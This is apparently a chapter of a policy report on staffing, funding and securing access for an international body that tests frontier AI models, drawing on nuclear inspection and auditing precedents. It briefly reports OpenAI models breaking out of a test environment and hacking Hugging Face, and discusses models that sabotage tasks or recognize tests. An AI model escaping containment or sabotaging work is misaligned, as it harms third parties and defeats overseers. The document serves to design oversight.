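Ed deHaan and three colleagues (2015) found nearly the opposite for lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged toughness by the damages the SEC won relative to the harm done, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC had named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, enforcement was tougher in cases handled by lawyers who later joined private firms, though there was some sign of leniency among a group based in Washington.

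The two jobs create different incentives. A patent examiner's future employer gains directly from each approval, and outsiders rarely notice one generous decision among hundreds. A securities lawyer's future employer is usually a firm that defends companies against the SEC and wants someone who knows how the agency wins. A judge and opposing lawyers have also seen the applicant at work. The studies also measure different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for favors to particular firms, while deHaan and colleagues compared the people who left with their colleagues. Able lawyers may win more cases and get more job offers even if the prospect of a job doesn't change how they behave.

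Evaluating AI models combines features of both jobs. An evaluator who finds and publishes a way around a model's safeguards impresses every developer. But the company being tested is also a likely future employer, one of only a handful that build frontier models. Leniency is most likely in the many decisions that outsiders don't see, such as when to stop searching for a dangerous capability or whether to call a result "inconclusive". The body should give evaluators public credit for what they find, and record how long and how thoroughly they searched when they find nothing.

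### Safeguards, and what each costs in recruits

A cooling-off period is a fixed time during which a former official may not take certain jobs. Senior American bank examiners, for example, may not work for a bank they were responsible for until a year after they leave. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that US federal salaries cluster just below the level at which a one-year restriction on contacting the former agency applies, which suggests that some officials give up a raise to avoid being restricted after they leave.

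The body could pay people during the waiting time. Suppose it has 100 evaluators who stay five years on average, so 20 leave each year. Paying each departing evaluator $150,000 for one more year would cost $3 million, a little over 1 percent of the $240 million budget in the earlier example. The harder problem is that a year away from frontier models significantly weakens an engineer's skills, and many good candidates would refuse the job because of it.

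A narrower rule would bar departing evaluators for a year from joining only those developers whose models they had tested in the previous twelve months, leaving them free to join a university, a government or another developer. This works only if each evaluator tests the models of only a few developers. Rotating evaluators quickly among all the companies, another common safeguard, would mean the rule barred them from the whole industry. Moving them every two years would be a sensible compromise, since it limits how close they get to one company and leaves most of the job market open.

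An international body would struggle to enforce a rule that bars former testers from joining developers whose models they recently tested. It would be simpler to make the developers promise not to hire them. The treaty would have to require the promise, because competition authorities often treat private agreements not to hire each other's staff as illegal.

Shares raise a different problem, because an evaluator who owns them gains from favoring the company even if it offers nothing new. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety in September 2026, told Axios (2026) that leaving before any shares had vested (become the employee's full property) meant having nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Few candidates will give up their shares this way. Someone two months from owning $2 million in shares will probably wait, and the body should let them, because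 a two-month delay would do it little harm.

New staff should sell all shares in AI developers and in companies with large stakes in them, though ordinary index funds could be exempt. Anyone who cannot find a buyer for shares in a private company should not work on any developer's tests until they sell, because an Anthropic shareholder could also profit from a harsh report on OpenAI. The US government lets officials who must sell assets postpone the tax on their gains, but an international body cannot change national tax law. A candidate whose shares have risen a lot in value could therefore face a large tax bill for taking the job.

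Recusal means stepping aside from matters in which one has an interest. A former Google employee could stay off Google's models for two years and work on everyone else's. This rule would deter few recruits, but it keeps the people who know a developer's systems best from testing them. They could still answer the testers' questions in writing, and the answers would be kept on file. Recusal is harder for leaders. If the head of testing came from OpenAI, a deputy with no ties to the company would have to sign the OpenAI findings, but the deputy might hesitate to criticize the company because the head decides on promotions. For that post, the founders should prefer someone who has never worked for a developer, even if that means accepting less expertise.

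The body could also pair each evaluator from industry with someone from a university or a government laboratory, and require both to sign each evaluation. In the earlier bribery example, having several testers see a result did more to keep them from staying silent about it than heavier penalties did. Pairing takes more staff time, and it fails if one partner always defers to the other, so the less experienced partner should write a first assessment alone.

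Higher pay would attract more candidates, up to a point. Paying 100 evaluators $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year. Paying them $400,000 each would cost $40 million, or 17 percent of the example budget, and matching a developer's $1.9 million in salary and shares would cost $190 million, or 79 percent. The body could afford $400,000 salaries, and there are precedents. Since 2002 the SEC has been able to pay above the normal federal scale, and the World Bank and the IMF compare their salaries with those of private firms as well as governments. But other UN staff would resent the higher pay, and governments might refuse to pay an engineer more than their own ministers earn. A separate allowance for scarce technical skills, as in Britain, is easier to defend and to remove later than a higher salary.

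Training its own people would reduce the body's dependence on industry in the long run. The International Atomic Energy Agency trains new inspectors for months and runs a traineeship for young graduates from developing countries. An AI body could take mathematicians, security specialists and recent doctoral graduates from countries that have no frontier developer. They would need a year or two of training and enough access to real models to learn on. Developers would hire some of the best, but the loss would be manageable if the body hired replacements early and held those who left to the same rules as other departing staff.

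Universities can also lend experts, though an academic post may hide ties to the industry. The US government often borrows experts from universities, which keep paying them. Georgetown University continued to pay Ben Buchanan while he worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and the government reimbursed it each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Buchanan's research center at Georgetown had received $97 million from a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. This indirect link does not show that anyone influenced Buchanan's advice, but an opponent could easily find one like it. As with officials on loan from governments, the body should pay borrowed academics itself. It should also publish who funds their laboratories, including gifts of computing time from developers.

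### Letting AI do part of the work

AI tools already save evaluators time. Testing an AI agent on a long task produces a transcript of everything it did, which can run to thousands of pages. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to read closely. Its optstop tool is meant to avoid spending computing power on tests that no longer need it.

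Suppose an evaluation takes 1,000 hours of expert work: 400 to write test software, 350 to read transcripts, 150 to design the tests, and 100 to judge the results and discuss them with the developer. If AI cuts the time for the first two tasks by 90 percent, they take 75 hours instead of 750, and the total falls to 325. The same staff could run about three times as many evaluations. But more than three-quarters of the remaining time would go to design and judgment, which depend most on experience. The body could hire fewer junior staff but would still need its senior people, who are the hardest to recruit and the most likely to have worked for a developer.

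The best tools come from the companies the body oversees. If the staff use a developer's model on the developer's servers, their questions may show the company which weaknesses they are looking for. The company can change or withdraw the model, and the model's safeguards may block legitimate work on pathogens or hacking. An agent with access to test systems is also a security risk. Stan reported that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

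Bias is harder to spot. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tend to rate their own writing above other text, and that this tendency grows with their ability to recognize their own writing. A developer's model might therefore rate another model from the same company too generously, even if nobody at the company intended it. The two models may also share blind spots because they learned from much of the same data. Using a competitor's model avoids this particular bias but lets a rival influence the evaluation.

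The body could run openly available models on its own computers, which would keep its questions private and prevent a developer from withdrawing the tool. These models are usually weaker than the newest commercial ones, so they might miss more. For the most important tests, the staff could use an open model and models from two different developers, and have people read every transcript on which the models disagree.

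The staff can also measure how much a tool misses. They could hide 100 known examples of bad behavior among 10,000 transcripts. If the tool finds 95 of them and also flags 38 real cases, they can estimate that there are 38 ÷ 0.95 = 40 real cases and that the tool missed two. Repeating this with transcripts from each developer's models would show whether the tool misses more cases in its own developer's models. The estimate holds only if the planted examples are as hard to notice as the real ones, and writing such examples takes the same expertise the body was short of.

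## Testing AI models without depending on their developers

Evaluators can be honest, expert and well paid and still publish the result a developer hoped for, because they can only judge what the developer lets them see. The developer can supply the model with its safeguards on when evaluators need them off, or allow five days for work that takes five weeks. It can also ask them to drop a paragraph from the report. Each of these may have a respectable reason, such as protecting a trade secret or meeting a release date, which makes it hard for evaluators to object.

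### How much a tester can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send a model questions may miss serious problems and struggle to explain the ones they find. With fuller access, testers can read the model's reasoning, retrain the model, or examine its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and needs to run. The table lists levels of access from least to most.

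| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Use the model as a customer would | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| Queries with the safeguards off | Measure what the model does when it doesn't refuse | Abilities that appear only after more training |
| Reasoning, and retraining on the developer's servers | Look for signs that the model recognizes a test, and train it to show hidden abilities | Anything the developer changes on its servers |
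| The weights | Run and examine the model on other computers, unobserved | How the developer trained it, and what other models it has |
| Records and staff | Read training logs and incident reports, and interview engineers | Models and records that nobody mentions |

Developers have a good argument against handing over their models' weights. A thief who copied them would have the company's most valuable product and could strip out its safeguards, and a body that stored the weights of every frontier model would be a prime target for intelligence services. Most tests could therefore run on the developer's machines, and the body could request the weights only for models that seem close to a danger threshold.

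Developers usually decide how much access outside testers get, and they attach conditions. A time limit can change a result without anyone noticing. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 2,000. Testers with time for 1,000 tasks have a 61 percent chance, or (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, of seeing no sabotage. They would need about 6,000 tasks to cut that chance to 5 percent. Testers in either case could truthfully report that they found no sabotage, so a report should always give the number of tasks and the failure rate the tests could have missed.

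Developers also ask testers to sign confidentiality agreements and let the company review a report before publication. It is reasonable for that review to remove trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon, but the developer should not have a right to approve the conclusions. In practice, it is easy to confuse removing sensitive details with controlling the findings. An oversight body could give the developer two weeks to mark passages it wants removed, let an official outside the testing team decide, and publish the report with a note wherever text was removed.

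### What developers have allowed

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, gave an unusually frank account of its working conditions in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025). It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training, but METR largely had to trust the answers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

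*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluation still happens mainly when a developer invites it or pays for it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic arranged some of this through the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator with an employee's access could see records and unreleased models that a remote tester would not know to ask for. But the evaluator would also spend each day among the company's staff, on terms the company wrote, which increases the risk of the cultural capture that Kwak described among bank regulators. Disputes about publishing the findings have already begun. Anthropic has since promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a standard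 Kalkar and colleagues call vague.

The UK AI Security Institute has government backing but no legal right to access AI models. It helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before that model's release in 2026. In September, however, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has still found dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release. But relying on voluntary access gives testers a reason to avoid offending the developers who grant it.

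The American testing center also relies on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump set up a voluntary system under which developers may offer the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

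### What the law requires

The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents leave doubts about compliance with the EU's AI Act, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They depend on a company offering its model in the EU, so they may not cover a model its developer uses only internally.

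American states have moved in the same direction, though mostly with voluntary schemes. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws as of October 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit of catastrophic risks by auditors who are financially independent of them. California will license verification organizations, but no developer has to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five such organizations. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months. An audit requirement does little unless the auditor can also demand the evidence. An international body would need that right written into its treaty, because negotiating a confidentiality agreement for each model would put its staff back in METR's position.

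### How nuclear inspectors learned to look for what nobody declared

Nuclear inspectors once depended on the people they inspected in much the same way. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors check the accounts, count and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if a country diverts enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Until the early 1990s, in practice, they checked whether the declaration was correct but seldom whether it was complete.

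Inspections in Iraq showed the difference between checking declared material and being free to search elsewhere. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center, near Baghdad, about twice a year during the 1980s and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret program to enrich uranium, partly at the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team photographed trucks carrying off enrichment equipment. Iraq then admitted to much of the program.

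In response, the agency's board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places and use information from member governments. The agency also adopted environmental sampling, in which an inspector wipes a wall or a machine with a cotton cloth and a laboratory looks for particles a few thousandths of a millimeter wide. The mix of uranium isotopes in a particle shows whether somebody enriched it, and cleaning rarely removes every trace. The agency sends the samples to its own laboratory and others in member countries, and codes them so that analysts don't know which country a sample came from.

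In 2003 Iran delayed International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors' access to a workshop in Tehran and renovated the building before letting them take samples. They still found enriched uranium, and Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. But some particles were more highly enriched than Iran's account could explain. After two years of analysis, the agency judged that most of these had probably arrived on second-hand imported parts, as Iran had said. Samples like these can show that a country's declaration is incomplete, but they may not show what the country was doing.

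The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, put these lessons into a treaty text that countries may choose to accept. Those that accept it must also declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already at the site. The country may cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer their question. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its program.

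The agency has no spies, so it also relies on governments' intelligence. American satellite photographs helped it identify two suspected waste sites in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them and announced that it was leaving the treaty. In 2003 the agency received documents that the American and British governments had treated as evidence that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. It quickly established that they were forgeries and told the Security Council. Governments may also hold back information until it is of little use. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, but the United States did not brief the agency until the following April, after Syria had cleared the site. The suppliers of some documents about Iran did not let the agency show them to Iran, so Iran could not properly answer the accusation.

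### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson is to check that a declaration is complete. An AI treaty could require each developer to declare every model above a certain size, including those it never sells, and let inspectors check the list against electricity bills, chip purchases, cloud-computing invoices and interviews. Hiding a very large training run would be difficult. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts at the rate assumed earlier for the body's own computers, 1.5 megawatts per thousand chips. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling plant and its power lines, but not what the chips are computing.

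AI models leave nothing comparable to the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors can detect. Someone can copy a model's weights to a disk in another building without leaving a trace there, and a smaller model that learned from a large one may need only a fraction of the large model's computing power. Inspectors can still check whether the model on a developer's servers is the one they tested by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. But they would have to calculate it on those servers, so they would still depend on the developer for access.

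Unlike nuclear inspectors, AI testers can buy an ordinary subscription under another name and compare its answers with those of the model the developer supplied for testing. This costs almost nothing, and a developer could hardly object in principle, since it offers the same service to the public. The comparison would reveal whether the developer had supplied a different model from the one it sells, but not whether it was hiding another model.

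Nuclear inspectors also have a clear quantity to look for, and a country needs time to turn diverted material into a weapon. AI testers have no such quantity and much less time. A larger, political difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognized nuclear powers to accept inspections, though each accepts some voluntarily. An AI treaty that similarly exempted the United States and China would leave out nearly all the frontier developers.

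The staff would find it hard to refuse intelligence from governments, because a rival government may be the only outsider that knows about an undeclared model. They should accept intelligence without giving any in return, as Hans Blix required of the Iraq inspectors, and should confirm it with their own evidence before using it in a finding. If a government will not let the accused developer see its intelligence, the staff should use it only to decide where to look.

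### Who chooses and pays outside testers

An oversight body could hire private testers for some of the work, and they would bring skills it cannot recruit. But developers that choose their own testers can shop around for a favorable result. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that was refused a top rating for risky mortgage securities could go to another agency.

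The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

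Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest errors would not produce. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants making most of the reduction. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment in 2015.

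The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the common pool or the repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's dangerous abilities. Still, the old auditors had the same training and equipment as the new ones, and were often the same firms, so the results strongly suggest that incentives caused most of the false readings.

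Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for independent verification organizations, licensed private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund. One public or non-profit body would license the testers and review their work, but would do no testing. A fund administrator inside that body, with its own governance, would choose and pay a tester for each job. Testers would bid by submitting a plan with the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. A company could object to a tester that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

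The administrator would pay testers for completing agreed stages, such as collecting the data or delivering the final report, and would not pay them more for a favorable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original tester could veto. Testers could not sell the companies advice on fixing the problems they found.

Under the paper's proposal, the tester's plan lists the access the company must provide, and the licensing body checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects proposes an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If evidence is still missing, the tester may report that there was too little to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot pass by withholding it. The company and the licensing body get the full report, regulators and courts get it when they need to act, and the public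 gets a statement of what the tester examined, the result and its limits.

An oversight body could adopt most of this scheme, with its governing body receiving at least a summary of the confidential findings. The publication rules are the weakest part, because a short public statement gives outside scientists too little information to find mistakes. Licensing also does not enlarge the small pool of qualified people, and Kalkar and colleagues admit that most of the institutions in their scheme do not exist. Random assignment would add less than it did in Gujarat, since a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favorite tester if only three were qualified. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal reason to be at the factory, whereas an AI tester can do nothing without access to the model, even if its incentives are perfect. The body would need the common fund, the legal right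 of access, and a few testers of its own to repeat some of the tests.

### When a government cuts access

Governments, as well as companies, can block access to a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

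The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed what it believed was the evidence and argued that other public models could do the same things. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the option of reimposing them.

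The government may have been right about the danger, and an oversight body would want someone to have the power to stop a dangerous release. But an order against foreign nationals would also cover nearly everyone on an international staff. Moving the testers to San Francisco would not help, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country.

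The US government has also controlled access through requests to developers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies", according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration dropped the request in October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Britain could do little but wait, even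 though it is a close ally with a respected laboratory.

A treaty could require each developer's home government to license the body's testers in advance, whatever their nationality, and to give perhaps 60 days' notice before withdrawing the license. A government that feared an imminent attack would probably ignore the notice period. The body could also keep a copy of the weights on its own computers, but export controls exist to keep such copies out of foreign countries, and the United States would be unlikely to allow one for the strongest models.

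Restricting market access may be better protection. If enough governments agreed not to admit a frontier model until the body had tested it, a developer whose government barred the testers would lose its customers in those countries and have good reason to lobby its government to let them back in. The participating countries would have to go without the newest models while the dispute lasted. The rule would also not affect a model that a developer built only for its own government.

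## How the AI bodies created so far are set up

None of the international AI bodies that existed in December 2026 can demand a model from its developer, so none has yet faced the pressure that a testing body would face. Their founders mostly chose the staff, money and offices that were quickest to arrange, which meant borrowed employees, donations and a host that already had space. Only the World AI Cooperation Organization has its own treaty.

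### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The other signers were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Neither the United States nor any EU country signed. Later signers, including Iran and Vietnam, brought the number of founding members to 38. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and Xinhua reported on November 9 that China had become the first country to ratify it.

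According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras's article-by-article review, the agreement has four purposes, which are to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap in access between countries, and deal with AI's risks together. The organization is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, encourage open-source work, and align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI, and its listed functions do not include testing models or inspecting data centers. The Chinese foreign ministry expects it to focus on practical help for developing countries.

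The agreement creates a Council of member states, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. It leaves much to rules that the Council has yet to adopt, including the powers of the Council's chair and the details of the finances. Magliveras describes no article on how long the head of the Secretariat serves or who may dismiss them. The chemical weapons treaty also didn't say who could dismiss the head of its secretariat, and José Bustani was removed from that post.

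The Council decides by consensus. If its members have tried everything and still disagree, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision, as long as two-thirds of all members are present. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could be enough with 29 members, and one vote with three. Those figures are too low if everyone present votes. With 29 members, the quorum is 20 (19.3 rounded up), and a decision needs 14 of those 20 votes (13.3 rounded up). With three members, the quorum is two, and both have to vote in favor.

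| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that can block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Abstentions lower these numbers, because rules of this kind usually ignore members who abstain. One abstention among 20 members would reduce the requirement to 13 votes, and if there were only two members, one could decide alone when the other abstained, which may be what Magliveras had in mind. The vote to dismiss Bustani had the same weakness, and requiring a majority of all members would fix it here too.

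If the organization had 38 members, China would have no veto and would need 12 allies to block a decision at full attendance, but with three members it would need only one ally to pass anything. Magliveras worries that the organization could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement. Even a short period like that could matter, because the first Council will probably write the procedural and financial rules and choose the first head of the Secretariat.

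Members will pay dues according to their class in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also take account of a member's level of development and ability to pay. A class system can spread the cost more evenly than a scale based on national income. For example, if China paid 50 units in the top class, seven members paid 10 units each and the other 30 paid one unit each in the lowest class, China would owe 50 of 150 units, or a third of the budget. On the UN scale without a cap, it would owe well over half, because no other founding member has an economy of comparable size.

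The organization may also take money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and it may earn income from joint projects. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organization's purposes. These conditions are looser than the WHO's ban on company money for norms and standards. A Chinese or Russian AI company could pay for work to align technical standards if the Council agreed. The rule against distorting the organization's purposes would not stop a donor from later threatening to withdraw its money, as Saudi Arabia did with the UN.

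Magliveras is more broadly concerned that one country, China, devised the organization and has done nearly all the work of setting it up. Others have suggested that China will use the organization to influence debates at the UN. Magliveras thinks the UN could hardly leave the organization out of those debates if the organization produced binding rules, but also blames the UN for failing to regulate AI itself. The concern about China is reasonable because it hosts the headquarters, has by far the strongest AI companies of any member, and will probably pay the most. The voting rules formally restrain China, but Lall's survey found that formal rules are a poor guide to how an organization runs in practice.

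### Forty scientists for the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel summarizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, and issues shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. It does not cover military AI or recommend policies. Its rules are in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as Resolution 79/325.

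The resolution told the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for three-year terms. The UN's *FAQ* says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which advises the Secretary-General on digital policy, reviewed the applications. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 in a recorded vote, with 117 governments in favor, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported. The United States also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

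The Secretary-General proposed exactly as many names as there were seats, so governments could accept or reject the list but could not choose among the candidates. This makes lobbying at the final vote mostly pointless and the earlier review more important. Outsiders can see much less of that review, so the American complaint has some merit, whatever its motive.

No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The nationality limit does not prevent more than two members from working in the same country. The UN lists two members as American, but eight hold posts at American universities, according to the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*. The other six come from the Philippines, Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Italy. This does not make them agents of the United States, but a panel with members from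 many countries can still share the outlook of a few universities.

Oweke pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, before the first report appeared, that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. According to the members' biographies, these are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A fifth member is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that builds its own models, and a sixth founded Alibaba's cloud business before moving to a Chinese laboratory. None of the biographies mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

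Before the Assembly settled the rules, the Oxford white paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group and putting companies in a separate advisory council. The final resolution includes neither proposal. The Panel has so few company employees that the limit would matter only if most of them joined the same group, but that could easily happen in a group on frontier models.

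Candidates for the UN Panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures current. As UN experts on mission, members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, or a Meta employee to step aside when the Panel assesses Meta's models. The EU's own scientific panel, which supports enforcement of the AI Act, excludes anyone who works for a provider of AI systems or has a contract with one. The UN's approach brings in people with inside knowledge of recent models. That knowledge is useful but hardly essential for a body that only summarizes published research, and the EU's approach makes the findings much easier to defend.

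### Who runs the Panel's secretariat

Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat of the UN Scientific Panel on AI to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN agencies compete for donors and for control of AI policy, and governments wanted to keep the Panel out of that competition. Yet Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the secretariat is in that office.

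The resolution doesn't name a host. In it, governments asked the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources" by drawing on the whole UN system, including a working group of UN agencies on AI. In practice, the digital office coordinates the secretariat. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 21 people. Nine come from the digital office, including the coordinator, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, and everyone who handles fundraising and communications. Three editors come from the United Nations University, and nine rapporteurs (note-takers) come from the telecommunication union, UNESCO, the UN's human rights office and other UN entities. So Oweke is right about the arrangement governments wanted, while Tucker and colleagues correctly describe the one that resulted. The resolution brought no new money,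 which probably favored an office that already had spare staff.

The secretariat has one good safeguard. The three editors answer to the Panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters. According to the UN, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The people who help write the report are therefore separate from the people who raise the money, a separation the World Bank's *Doing Business* analysts lacked. But there are only three editors, and the Panel relies on the digital office for nearly everything else.

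Governments also do not approve the AI panel's text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years. In the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding its administration and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Because governments do not have to approve its text, the AI panel has published quickly. It first met on March 3, 2026, and published its preliminary report on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. In September it issued its first brief, on the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together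 in 2026* (2026).

Leaving governments out of the writing makes a report faster to produce, but governments can then more easily ignore it. The resolution contains almost no working procedures because governments could not agree on them, so the scientists have to invent their own rules for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts and settling disagreements. Oweke notes that most of the scientists know little about UN politics.

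The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). The Assembly may also decide in its session beginning that September whether to keep the Panel's terms of reference. Although the members' terms run until February 2029, the Panel as a whole is in much the same position as an executive head hoping for reappointment, because it will publish its most important report shortly before governments review its future.

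### Criticism of the first report

The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. It says the Panel could not have done its work without them. The resolution also invites companies to contribute, provided the UN makes the contributions public, but no AI developer is among those thanked.

Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that naming the donors is not enough. The report gives no amounts or conditions, does not separate money from help in kind, and includes no declarations of the members' interests. They do not treat this as evidence of capture. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and with its reports, and the climate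 panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to follow the most open of these practices.

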